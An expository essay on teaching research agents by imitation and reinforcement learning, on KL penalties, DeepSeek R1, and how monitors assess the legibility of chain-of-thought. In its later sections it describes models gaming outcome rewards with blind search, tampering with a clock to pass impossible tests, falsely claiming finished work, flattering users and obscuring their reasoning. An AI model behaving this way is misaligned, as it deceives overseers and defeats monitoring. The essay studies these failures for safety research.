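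Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The learner attempts the task, and an expert says what they would have done in each situation the learner reached. Developers add these answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat. The method beat earlier ones at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Using it to teach research would take a lot of work, because the expert, like the reviewer in Byrnes's aircraft example, would have to understand a stranger's half-finished project well enough to choose its next step.

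More recent theory suggests that the quadratic bound may be avoidable. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed behaviour cloning with the log-likelihood objective above. They found that the number of demonstrations needed for a given accuracy need not grow with the length of the task. This result has three main conditions: the total reward for a run must stay within a fixed range however long the run is, the set of behaviours the learner might adopt must not be too complex, and that set must include the expert's behaviour. If the total reward can grow with every step, the loss grows linearly with the task's length, not quadratically, provided the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner uses the same weights at every step.

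Language models use the same weights at every step, but human researchers do not always act the same way in the same situation. Foster and colleagues found that when experts vary like this, an imitator's error can unavoidably grow with the square of the task's length unless some further condition holds, such as being able to recover from errors. It is also unclear whether any setting of a model's weights would make it behave exactly as a researcher does. In simplified text-generation experiments, performance was largely independent of length, though the results were less clear-cut than in simulated walking and an Atari game.

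Text agents are at least better placed than robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, as a robot arm's movements do, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task even in a stable system. That result does not apply to an agent that chooses among tokens, although it might apply to one that controls laboratory equipment directly. For research agents that write text and code, the older bound is best read as a warning about runs in which nothing prompts the agent to recover, and how often that happens in real research is an empirical question.

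### What the human record leaves out

Even perfect imitation can only reproduce what the data contain, and most of the written record of research consists of finished papers. In the BBC talk *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Peter Medawar (1964) argued that papers misrepresent the thinking behind the work, though he did not accuse scientists of inventing facts. The results section presents facts as if the scientist had gathered them without any expectations, and the scientist asks whether they mean anything only in the discussion. In real research, an expectation comes first and determines which experiments the scientist runs and which observations seem relevant. Medawar thought that hypotheses come from guesswork or inspiration and that only their testing is strictly logical. He wanted papers to put the discussion first.

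A model trained to predict papers in their usual form learns to write the steps of a study in their published order. Those papers present the hypothesis that survived, worded to fit results the researcher already had, and seldom mention the ones that failed. The model may therefore learn how to report a study without learning how to conduct one. The student's rewritten notebook has the same fault, but here it occurs throughout the literature.

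Published research may leave out much of the work behind it. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) examined AI agents' runs on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks, and found that 59.2% of the tokens went to dead ends that a publication would omit. The share may be higher or lower for people, but readers of their publications wouldn't see the dead ends either.

One could ask researchers to fill in what their papers omit. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, identify three obstacles to this:

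- Papers rarely say in what order things happened.
- Only the researchers know why they took each step.
- People have limited access to their own past reasoning, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977.

Code versions and experiment logs can establish the order of events, but no comparable record can confirm a researcher's stated reason. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people who say their thoughts aloud while they work can give good evidence of what they are attending to, but that asking them to explain themselves invites them to construct a reason. On that view, notes made during a project should be better training data than explanations written afterwards, though the notes will still omit whatever the researcher never put into words.

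The final text of an idea is also a poor guide to how well someone developed it. For each of 26 research ideas, Li and Chen paired the version that the researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge shown only the final texts preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs, and letting the judge search the literature did not prevent this. A model trained to imitate the text of successful ideas could therefore learn to sound convincing without learning what made the ideas work.

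### Rebuilding the missing steps

Li and Chen propose recording projects as they happen, in a format they call the Research Progress Graph. The graph represents a project as a network of eight kinds of item: research questions, versions of the idea, insights, challenges, literature searches, papers or other resources, experiment plans, and results. Each link between items has a position in time and a note of the reasoning behind it.

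One of their cases began with the problem of learning to turn tables into sentences from only a few hundred examples. The researchers noticed that a model could learn to copy words from the table with so few examples but could not learn to write fluently. They then reread a paper about a network that switches between generating words and copying them. Because the two functions were separate, the researchers could replace the part that generated words with a pretrained language model and keep the rest. A finished paper would show the combination, but the graph also records why the two parts were compatible, which an imitator would need to know to find the next such combination.

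The format so far covers eight projects, all in machine learning and language processing, with steps that the researchers had explained in annotations or in their own writing. These projects show that the format works, but they are far too few to train a model on.

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*. They used commits, the changes that programmers save in a code repository's history. Starting with about 15,000 papers from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, they found matching repositories for about 5,000. Most of these had too little history from before publication. A language model grouped the remaining commits into research decisions, such as testing a new method or adding a comparison, and the researchers' software discarded any decision it could not trace to specific lines of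 code. The resulting dataset, ResearchTrails, contains 13,271 decisions from 599 projects, about 4% of the original papers.

About 76% of these decisions survived to the end of the project. Researchers replaced another 12% and abandoned 12% without a clear replacement. Papers usually omit these discarded decisions. The true share of dead ends is probably higher, since people often try something for an afternoon and never commit it. Projects with tidy histories may also be unusual. A commit shows what a researcher changed but seldom why, so the model that wrote the descriptions had to infer purposes from the code and from the finished paper's title and abstract, which could have introduced some of the hindsight that Medawar complained about.

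The data still seem useful. Gong and colleagues report that training on these histories made models better at choosing the next research step in new projects. They also distilled the histories into general advice for models to consult. One recurring pattern was to build a small, simple version of a problem when several causes could explain a result. Agents could apply this procedure in other projects, and a reviewer could recognise it.

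Other developers avoid the shortage of human records by using records of agents at work. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) does this because papers and repositories leave out failed experiments and debugging. These records can be complete, but they show how a model does research, which may differ from how a person does it.

### Faraday, an agent trained to replicate papers

Replication looks like a natural way to teach human procedure, because the agent has to reconstruct work that people have done. Falck, Sabri and colleagues at the AI laboratory Inherent trained an agent called Faraday on this task in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026). They created 310 tasks by removing individual results figures from 100 papers in machine learning and its scientific applications. Faraday receives a paper without the figure and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a graphics processor to reproduce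 the figure. If the original experiment is too large, Faraday must design a smaller one that tests the same claim. It can delegate coding to Codex, an OpenAI coding agent that runs a much larger model.

Faraday's developers started with Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available language model, and trained it further only by reinforcement learning, without having it copy people as they replicated papers. Any human procedure it imitates therefore comes from Qwen's earlier training. The judge that decides the reward uses the original figure as evidence, and Faraday is not trained to predict it.

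For each task, a language model writes a scoring guide without seeing the original figure. A coding agent then inspects the figure, Faraday's code and the full record of its run. It scores the attempt on five criteria:

1. How closely does the new figure match the original?
2. How well does the attempt support the paper's claim?
3. Does the experiment carry out and test what the paper describes?
4. Did the agent use its computing time well?
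5. Did it follow its instructions and avoid cheating?

The reward is the average of these scores over three separate judgements. Faraday makes eight attempts at each task, and training strengthens the behaviour in attempts that score above the group's average. The judge also estimates how much each turn in an attempt contributed, so that some turns receive more credit than others. The reward covers both the result and how the agent reached it, and human standards enter mostly through the judge.

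Before this training, Qwen with the same tools was the weakest system tested. Afterwards, it outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine learning tasks, which it had trained on, and on 60% of the tasks from other sciences, which were new to it. Its average score on the tasks from other sciences was 6% above Claude's and 8% above GPT-5.5's. Describing good practice in a prompt was evidently no substitute for the training, since the developers spent 24 rounds improving GPT-5.5's instructions and barely raised its score.

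A careful supervisor would notice some of the differences. One paper had tested whether an agent in Minecraft could learn skills and use them on new tasks. Faraday ran the learning phase, while Claude's best attempt supplied ready-made skills and so never tested the claim. In a materials science task, Faraday repeated each training run five times and reported the spread, whereas GPT-5.5 trained once at each size. Falck and colleagues chose these examples from the tasks on which Faraday had its largest lead, so they show what it can do, not how it usually behaves. Faraday only matched Claude on the judge's scores for integrity and for faithful implementation.

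The evidence that people would agree with the judge is modest. The judge's agreement with human experts was 0.19, against 0.30 between two experts, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. This comparison used the tasks on which the judge disagreed most with a simpler automated judge, so they were probably hard to rank. In a second study, experts looked at 41 attempts in which the judge had given Faraday a strong advantage, and preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29. This supports the judge's ratings of Faraday's best work but does not show that people prefer its work on average.

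Falck and colleagues write that Faraday behaves more like a human scientist than its rivals do. They did not compare its runs with runs by people, so it is safer to conclude that Faraday does more of what the scoring guides reward, which is the kind of thing good researchers do. Faraday therefore moved towards good research practice through reward, without human demonstrations of the task to copy.

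### Can an imitator copy the way people learn?

Researchers also change as they work, and after two years on a problem they understand ideas that would have meant nothing to them at the start. Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, argues that training a model to imitate people cannot reproduce this process. He thinks language models are good at imitating a person before and after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but cannot imitate the learning itself, at least not in a way that would extend to a field absent from their training data.

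AlphaZero illustrates the disagreement. It improves by playing itself, searching ahead at each move and adjusting its weights after the games. A developer could easily train another model to copy its moves at any given strength. But suppose AlphaZero trains from scratch to a chess rating of 2500, about grandmaster level, and then stops. The developer trains a language model on all the games AlphaZero played during that training, freezes the language model's weights, and asks it to keep improving to 3500, far beyond any human player. Byrnes is confident that the language model would fail.

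Byrnes's reason is that AlphaZero improved by changing its weights over millions of steps, and the imitator would have to reproduce the effect of those changes while its own weights stayed fixed. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible program and discover AlphaZero's learning algorithm among them. Real training only finds the language model that best fits the record, and Byrnes sees no reason why that model should contain a different learning algorithm and run it for millions of steps. In practice, he says, the way to find out what a large learning algorithm will do is to run it, and a developer who does that is no longer relying on imitation.

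The most common reply is that a model can learn within a run by writing notes. It reads the notes at the next step, so it can build one conclusion on another even though its weights are frozen. A model could write out AlphaZero's search as text, listing positions, evaluating the possible moves and revising its estimates. Defenders of imitation would also give the model a chess simulator and let it play as many games as AlphaZero did, because they think the comparison would otherwise be unfair.

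Byrnes answers with a thought experiment in which developers give a model several linear algebra textbooks and unlimited space for notes, but its training data contain nothing about the subject. He predicts that it would fail to do new work in the field, because every sentence in the textbooks relies on concepts it does not have, and it would understand its own notes no better. A person would make progress because studying changes the person. His critics reply that a capable model could write explanations suited to how it processes text, and that reinforcement learning could train it to do this well. Nobody in the exchange had run the experiment.

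Some researchers have tried something close to the AlphaZero test on a smaller scale, by training models on records of other programs learning to perform tasks. In the discussion under the post, one commenter offered such a result as a counterexample, because the imitator could reportedly learn tasks very different from the one it had trained on. Byrnes asked whether it had ever outperformed everything in its training data, and the commenter pointed to a graph in which it scored higher than the program it had copied. Byrnes replied that the imitator had probably also seen a later, better part of that program's history, so it could have learned the winning strategy without learning how to find one. The commenter accepted this about the graph but still thought, less confidently, that the results on new tasks showed real learning. As a cleaner test, Byrnes suggested cutting off the histories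 before the original program stops improving, then checking whether the imitator does better than anything in its training data.

Another objection is that Byrnes has found a limit of one kind of model, not of imitation. Standard language models can perform only a fixed number of successive operations for each token, and a design with a richer internal memory might be able to imitate a learner. Byrnes's claim also covers only models trained by imitation, and he does not conclude from it that language models in general are weak or cannot become far more capable. One critic added that much AI research needs few new concepts because existing fields already supply them. If so, an agent could do a great deal of useful research by recombining what it absorbed in training, and its inability to learn as people do would matter mainly on long projects that depart from existing knowledge.

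Those are also the projects in which an overseer would most want the agent to remain like the people it imitated. If Byrnes is right, developers who want agents to keep learning must add a way of updating the weights besides imitation, and that method is not guaranteed to preserve what the agent learned by imitation. For example, a program that learned Pac-Man from people who avoided eating the ghosts would soon start eating them if its developers then trained it on the score.

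## How reinforcement learning changes imitated behaviour

Few language model developers train on the score alone, as in the Pac-Man example. They usually start from a model that already imitates people and add a KL penalty. How much imitated behaviour survives depends on the balance between the score and the penalty, and a short calculation shows how suddenly that balance can shift.

### The objective and its solution

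Call the imitator π₀ and the model in training π. For a trajectory x, π(x) is the probability that the model produces it, and r(x) is the reward it earns. Training searches for the model that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

E[r(x)] is the average reward over the trajectories the model produces. The KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler, measures how far the model has moved from the imitator:

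KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x))

The sum runs over all trajectories. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the new model often does things the imitator rarely did. β sets how strongly the new model is penalized for departing from the imitator. Training on human preferences and training on answers that a program can check both fit this form, and according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) they differ only in where the reward comes from. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, call the penalty "ubiquitous", though developers implement it in many variants.

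The best possible model under this objective has a simple form:

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

Each trajectory keeps its old probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Dividing by Z, the sum of these products over all trajectories, makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) derives the result for whole agent runs by rewriting the objective as

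J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

Training cannot change β log Z, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so J is highest when π equals π*.

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) treat the imitator as a prior belief about what to produce and the reward as evidence that updates it. Without the KL penalty there is no prior, and the best model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring trajectories, however unlikely the imitator was to produce them. This would happen even if the reward captured exactly what people want. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that the penalty opposes this pressure without removing it, so developers have to tune the penalty's weight, β, carefully.

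### A worked example

Suppose an imitator working on the leaf classifier does careful research in 98% of its runs and uses the blind search in the other 2%. Careful runs earn a reward of 0.6 and search runs earn 1.0, because the reward depends only on the validation score, which the search directly increases.

At β = 0.1, the two kinds of run have these weights before normalisation:

- Careful research: 0.98 × exp(0.6/0.1) = 0.98 × 403 ≈ 395
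- Search: 0.02 × exp(1.0/0.1) = 0.02 × 22,026 ≈ 441

The search therefore rises from 2% of runs to 441/(395 + 441), or about 53%. Other values of β give very different results:

| β | Share of runs that search | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 0.61 |
| 0.2 | 13% | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 53% | 0.81 |
| 0.05 | 98% | 0.99 |

The change is abrupt because reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a search run by exp(0.4/β), where 0.4 is the gap in reward. Halving β squares this factor, from about 55 at β = 0.1 to about 2,981 at β = 0.05, while the imitator's initial odds favoured careful research by only 49 to 1.

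In this example, the search scores higher and happens to record almost no reasons, so training for the score makes the typical record harder to follow. Nobody rewarded illegibility, and the developer may never have thought about it.

The result of this toy example depends heavily on some of its assumptions, such as that all careful runs are equally successful. Suppose instead that half of them earn 1.0 and half earn 0.2, which keeps the average at 0.6. At β = 0.1 the search then rises only to about 4%, because training can strengthen the many careful runs that succeed. Whether the imitated procedure survives depends more on how often it scores very well than on its average score.

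The formula also describes the end point of perfect training, but real training can strengthen only what the model tries. If the model makes 16 attempts at a task, a method it uses 2% of the time has about a 28% chance of appearing at least once, while a method it uses once in a million attempts will hardly ever appear. The formula also treats the whole trajectory as the agent's choice, although chance and the agent's tools determine part of it.

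Finally, the example assumes that the reference model never changes. If a developer trains to the optimum at β = 0.1, makes the result the new reference and trains again, the reward factor applies twice. This gives the same result as one round at β = 0.05, with the search making up more than 98% of runs, even though neither round looks drastic compared with its own reference.

### Three pressures on legibility

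Reinforcement learning can make an agent's record harder to follow in at least three ways. It can select methods that score better but are harder to explain. It can let the reasoning text drift when no reward depends on how the text reads. And if developers penalize length, it can remove steps that a reader needs. None of these effects necessarily reduces legibility, and each can increase it.

The pressure in the worked example is selection. It improves legibility when the legible method scores better and leaves it intact when the two methods score equally, since equal rewards keep the odds at 49 to 1 for any β. If a developer measured the leaf classifiers on photographs from a new camera and the rewards were reversed, the search would fall below 0.04% of runs at β = 0.1. A reward that gives low scores to luck and shortcuts therefore protects careful procedure, even if it doesn't score procedure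 directly.

Selection also narrows what a model does. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a frequent result of training on checkable answers, in which the model becomes more likely to be right on its first try but less likely to find a right answer in several tries, and may lose skills it had before. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* shows that with a weak KL penalty the optimum itself tends to concentrate on few behaviours, so the narrowing need not mean that training failed. A research agent could lose some of the variety that makes exploration useful. But a narrower agent may also be easier to learn to read, and Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, link early gains in monitorability partly to this kind of narrowing.

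An outcome reward scores only the answer, so two trajectories that reach the same answer get the same reward, even if one reasons in plain English and the other in text that people can't read. The formula then exactly preserves the imitator's preference for plain English. Any drift must come from something else, such as a very small β, a reference model that changes during training, chance differences in which attempts succeed, or odd wording that slightly helps the model.

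In a well-known case, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". One contributor to the forum discussion *The unintelligibility is ours* doubts that this is an efficient code, since it repeats the same word several times in a row. The contributor compares it to the way a language drifts, since nothing rewards o3 for writing like a person. In the talk *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, an OpenAI researcher says that models already use words in idiosyncratic ways, but that it is unclear how much this hampers monitoring.

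Reasoning text should stay informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found that outcome training on geometry problems led a small model to write out slopes, line equations and the final intersection, which another model could check. But on problems that involved rotating and cropping grids of numbers, accuracy could improve while the text shrank to a vague plan or a restatement of the task. When the written reasoning on a task ended up both unused and uninformative, a model trained to answer immediately did about as well, so informative reasoning was not needed to earn the reward.

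OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* gives a reason to leave a model's written reasoning unrewarded. A model that never loses reward for what it writes there has no incentive to hide anything, and training favours the reasoning that most helps it reach a good answer. But rewards on the answer can still affect the reasoning, and *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways this can happen. A model trained to make its answers look safe may generalise and make its reasoning look safe too. Also, each token depends on the ones before it, so harmless-looking reasoning can make a harmless-looking answer more likely, and training then reinforces both.

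Developers penalise length because every token takes computing time. If the penalty is 0.02 per thousand tokens, a run that reaches the same result in 5,000 fewer tokens gains 0.1 in reward, and at β = 0.1 its odds relative to the longer run rise by a factor of about 2.7. The gain is the same whether the model cuts repetition or an explanation of equal length. If the model's no-CoT capability is low, it cannot drop the real steps without losing accuracy, so repetition is the easiest thing to cut, and the record improves. As the model becomes able to do more of the work without writing it down, the penalty increasingly removes steps that only the reader needed.

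In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested how useful shorter reasoning is to a less capable reader. They gave weak models progressively longer portions of the reasoning from 12 stronger ones and recorded how often the weak models could then finish the problem. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate of the 12, wrote the least repetitive reasoning and was among the more concise, but ranked 11th at helping the weak models. Kimi-K2-Thinking, which tied for third in accuracy, ranked first, although its reasoning was long-winded and repetitive.

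This comparison does not isolate the effect of a length penalty, because the models differ in many other ways. The rankings stayed broadly similar after Roytburg and colleagues adjusted for length, so what a model includes matters more than how much it writes. They cite other work in which wordy reasoning made oversight harder for weak models. A developer who wants short records that people can still follow would have to check that readers can fill in the missing steps, because a token count does not measure this.

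### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and R1

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published two models, one trained with readable examples and one without. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both, and a version of the paper later appeared in *Nature* as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

The developers trained R1-Zero from a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by reinforcement learning alone. They skipped fine-tuning on demonstrations because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They also thought that solutions written by people often leave out the reflection and checking that a model needs to learn. As with Faraday, training compared groups of attempts at the same question, here 16 at a time. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the model had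 put its reasoning and answer in the required places, but not on what the reasoning said.

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its responses grew much longer, and words associated with checking, such as "mistake", "verify" and "wait", became five to seven times as frequent. Outcome rewards had strengthened human-looking habits that an overseer would welcome. Some of these habits came from the pretraining data, which DeepSeek notes contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. Reinforcement learning therefore had examples of worked reasoning to build on, even without a separate stage of demonstrations.

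The same training produced text that was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought. DeepSeek suggests that the mixing arose because the pretrained model had learned mostly from those two languages. The KL penalty did little to prevent it. Its coefficient was only 0.001, although this is not directly comparable with β in the leaf example because DeepSeek rescaled the rewards within each group. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps of the 10,400-step run, so the penalty limited how fast R1-Zero changed but did not keep it near its starting point.

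For R1, DeepSeek wanted reasoning that users would find natural. The developers took these steps:

1. They collected thousands of questions, had R1-Zero attempt each several times, and kept attempts with correct answers in a readable format.
2. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style. A language model used these as examples to rewrite more, and people checked the results.
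3. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base on this small set, then applied reinforcement learning with an added reward for consistent language.
4. They sampled about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, discarding reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. They added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned again.
5. They ran a final stage of reinforcement learning for reasoning, helpfulness and harmlessness.

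The language reward is the fraction of words in the chain of thought that are in the target language. DeepSeek added it directly to the rest of the reward. For an English question, a chain of thought that is 90% English earns a language reward of 0.9, whether or not it makes sense.

R1's readable examples were R1-Zero's solutions put into a more human voice, not records of people solving problems. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or to avoid the first person, while R1 more often writes "I". DeepSeek warned that this style may lead users to trust the model more than they should, and that the vivid reasoning mainly reflects choices its engineers made. The developers made R1's reasoning more human-like for the sake of users, but did not test whether this made the text more faithful.

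To measure how the language reward affects performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller model, with 7 billion parameters, with and without it, starting both versions from the same readable examples. Language consistency declined steadily during training without the reward but stayed stable with it. The reward made coding results slightly worse and had no clear effect on mathematics. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken a trait learned by imitation, and that a reward can preserve the trait with little loss of performance. However, the trait in this case was keeping to one language, which is far easier to measure than stating a hypothesis or testing it fairly.

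The scores of the full-size models at each stage, as percentages, are less tidy:

| Test | R1-Zero | After readable examples | After first reinforcement learning | Final R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 65.9 |

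The final R1 was much better than R1-Zero at coding and slightly better on AIME, but it still scored lower on the Chinese mathematics olympiad and on graduate-level science questions. Readability may account for some of that gap, but the table can't confirm this because the two models also differed in their data, rewards and number of training stages. DeepSeek attributes the low scores after training on readable examples to the small number of examples, and that version had not yet had any reinforcement learning. The 7-billion-parameter experiment gives a cleaner estimate of how much readability reduces performance, though it covers only the language reward.

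Researchers later disagreed about how readable R1 was. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reported that R1, R1-Zero and another model, QwQ, often produced nonsensical phrases and random words before returning to a coherent answer. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* reran the R1 experiment with the same 100 science questions on a different company's servers, and the average illegibility score fell from 4.3 to 2.3. About a fifth of the original responses had scored 7 or higher, but none in the rerun scored above 5. R1 also answered more questions correctly, which suggests that the first company had been running a damaged version of the model. The original experimenter agreed that faulty hosting had contaminated the results. The rerun did not cover R1-Zero, whose poor readability DeepSeek itself had reported.

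### What later reasoning models do

Developers have mostly followed R1 in giving a model examples before reinforcement learning. Xiong and colleagues say it is common practice to fine-tune a model on long chains of thought and then apply reinforcement learning on checkable answers. They note that leading models often go through several stages of reinforcement learning. The examples usually give the model a workable way to reason as well as a readable style, so a developer who cares only about performance still has a reason to include them.

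Yu and colleagues tested this on eight puzzle tasks where outcome training had left the reasoning almost useless to a reader. They first fine-tuned the model on reasoning from o3-mini, a stronger model, with the final answers left out. They had asked o3-mini to explain each solution as if teaching a student. They then applied the same outcome rewards as before. With 64 fine-tuning examples, another model's score for recovering the answer from the reasoning alone was about 0.65, compared with less than 0.1 with none. Even two or eight examples helped. Accuracy also rose, from about 0.3 without examples to between 0.5 and 0.63 with the larger sets.

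Legible demonstrations improved the model's performance on these tasks, and reinforcement learning built on the behaviour they taught instead of eroding it. The weak model probably could not find a sound method by trial and error, so the examples gave it both a method and an incentive to keep using it. That advantage should shrink once a model can find its own high-scoring methods. The puzzles also had short solutions and clear answers, whereas a research agent has to choose what to investigate and can raise its score without learning anything.

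## Whether written reasoning stays informative as models improve

The models that Yu and colleagues trained on puzzles were small. An overseer of research agents also needs to know whether the reasoning of leading models still shows what those models did. In December 2025, OpenAI found that it mostly did. Nine months later, the company reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was harder to monitor than its earlier models.

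Both findings come from tests in which a monitor, normally another language model, reads an agent's output and predicts something about the agent's behaviour. Researchers need to know the right answer to grade the monitor, but that answer is often hidden. For example, they can't look up whether a hint influenced the agent or which theorem it relied on.

### Three kinds of test

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper behind OpenAI's December results, get round this problem in three ways.

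In an intervention test, researchers change one feature of a task and see whether the model's behaviour changes. They might ask a multiple-choice question many times, and in half the attempts add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is D. If the model chooses D much more often with the hint, the hint must have caused the difference, so the monitor should find signs of it in the reasoning. In a more realistic version, the model diagnoses a patient from case notes, first without one section, such as the laboratory tests, and then with it. The monitor has to tell whether that section influenced the diagnosis.

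Process tests use problems with only a few known ways to solve them. In one physics question, a muon, an unstable particle with an average lifetime of two millionths of a second, travels 1,000 metres before it decays. Dividing the distance by the lifetime gives 500 million metres per second, which is faster than light. A model has to use relativity to find the true speed, and experts identified three ways to do so. A model that answers correctly almost certainly used one of these methods, and the monitor checks whether the reasoning shows that method.

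Outcome-property tests use tasks whose results reveal what the model did. Some are coding problems with an impossible requirement, such as a length limit far too short for any working solution. If the model's code passes the problem's tests anyway, the model must have tampered with something, and the monitor looks for evidence of that decision. In one run, the model considered replacing the program's clock and called this "arguably cheating".

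The process test is closest to what an overseer of research wants, because it checks whether the record contains the steps that produced the result. It is also the hardest to apply to research, because experts can't list all the sensible ways to improve a leaf classifier as they can the ways to calculate a muon's speed. An intervention test would be more practical for research. A developer could tell the agent in half its runs that the photographs were labelled carelessly, and see whether it spent more time checking labels in those runs. The developer could then ask a monitor to find the reason in the trajectory.

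### How the score works

The score combines the true positive rate (how often the monitor flags cases that have the property) with the true negative rate (how often it doesn't flag cases that lack the property).

score = true positive rate × true negative rate

Suppose a model attempts an impossible coding task 200 times and cheats in 40 of them:

| | Monitor flags the run | Monitor does not |
|---|---|---|
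| Model cheated | 36 | 4 |
| Model did not cheat | 8 | 152 |

The true positive rate is 36/40, or 0.90, and the true negative rate is 152/160, or 0.95. The score is their product, 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flags every run scores zero, and one that decides by coin toss scores about 0.25.

Simple accuracy would be misleading here. If the model cheated in only two of 200 runs, a monitor that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate but would score zero on this measure. As long as the monitor's two rates stay the same, the score also doesn't change with how often a model cheats, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat more or less often.

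This feature also makes the score a poor guide to an overseer's workload. A monitor with both rates at 0.99 scores 0.98. If the model cheats in 100 of 10,000 runs, that monitor correctly flags 99 runs and wrongly flags another 99, so half of its alarms are false. Guan and colleagues did not adjust their monitors to limit false alarms, and they expect fewer false alarms in ordinary use.

Process tests use only the true positive rate. A model that gets the muon's speed wrong may have chosen a valid method and then made an arithmetic error, so the researchers have no clear negative cases and set the true negative rate to 1. They wrote a separate set of negative examples to check that the monitor does not report a theorem when the reasoning doesn't use one.

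Intervention tests need a different adjustment because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that guesses among four options without the hint, and so picks the hinted one 25% of the time. When given the hint, it follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, so it picks the hinted option 85% of the time. The difference is 60 percentage points, so the hint must explain at least 0.60/0.85, or 71%, of the hinted answers. A monitor that flags at least that share gets the full true-positive score, while one that flags 40% gets 0.40/0.71, or about 0.57. This standard is lenient because the hint actually caused 94% of the hinted answers in the example, so a monitor could miss a quarter of those and still get the full score.

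Researchers also disagree about what monitorability means. Guan and colleagues treat it as depending on both the agent and the monitor, so a better monitor can raise the score of an unchanged agent. Xiong and colleagues use the same score but treat monitorability as a property of the agent alone. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it more broadly, as how well people can tell from any available evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. An agent with uninformative reasoning could be highly monitorable under this definition if its actions were easy to understand.

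### Why the early results were reassuring

OpenAI ran 13 evaluations of these kinds, with GPT-5 Thinking as the usual monitor. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A monitor that read only the reasoning did much better than one that read only the actions and final answers, and a monitor that read everything usually did best. All the monitors were OpenAI models, so they may have been better at interpreting other OpenAI models.

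Written reasoning is most informative about the parts of a task that a model cannot do without it, which explains some of the exceptions. In one set of tasks, the tools failed or essential information was missing, and the model sometimes pretended to have finished the work. Monitors missed some of these cases, probably because a model can tell that lie without working anything out. OpenAI also reports very low scores on tests of flattery, which check whether the user's own stake or opinion sways the model's judgement of whether someone in an anecdote behaved badly. A model can also favour the user without working anything out.

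Reinforcement learning seemed to do little harm to monitorability in the two large training runs that Guan and colleagues followed, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Average monitorability rose at the start of both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable fall in the middle of the Codex Max run. These changes mostly followed the amount of reasoning the model wrote. Two runs at one company are not much evidence. The researchers also still expected that length penalties could eventually teach models to leave out reasoning the answer did not require.

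They also checked that their evaluations would detect a decline. In a separate experiment, they rewarded a smaller model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became drastically shorter, with some reduced to a single filler word such as "Weasel", and the score fell sharply. When they instead penalised the model for mentioning three specific topics, the score dropped on only one of the 13 evaluations. A developer who ran only a few of them could easily miss such a narrow loss.

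Xiong and colleagues also found that training on checkable answers raised monitorability, though less so with hard problems and longer responses. Research agents may therefore benefit less, because their problems are hard and their records are long. The result for longer responses seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding about length, but OpenAI compared lengths mainly by changing how much effort a model spent on the same tasks. A response can also be long because the problem is difficult or the model repeats itself, so an overseer should not assume that a longer record is more informative.

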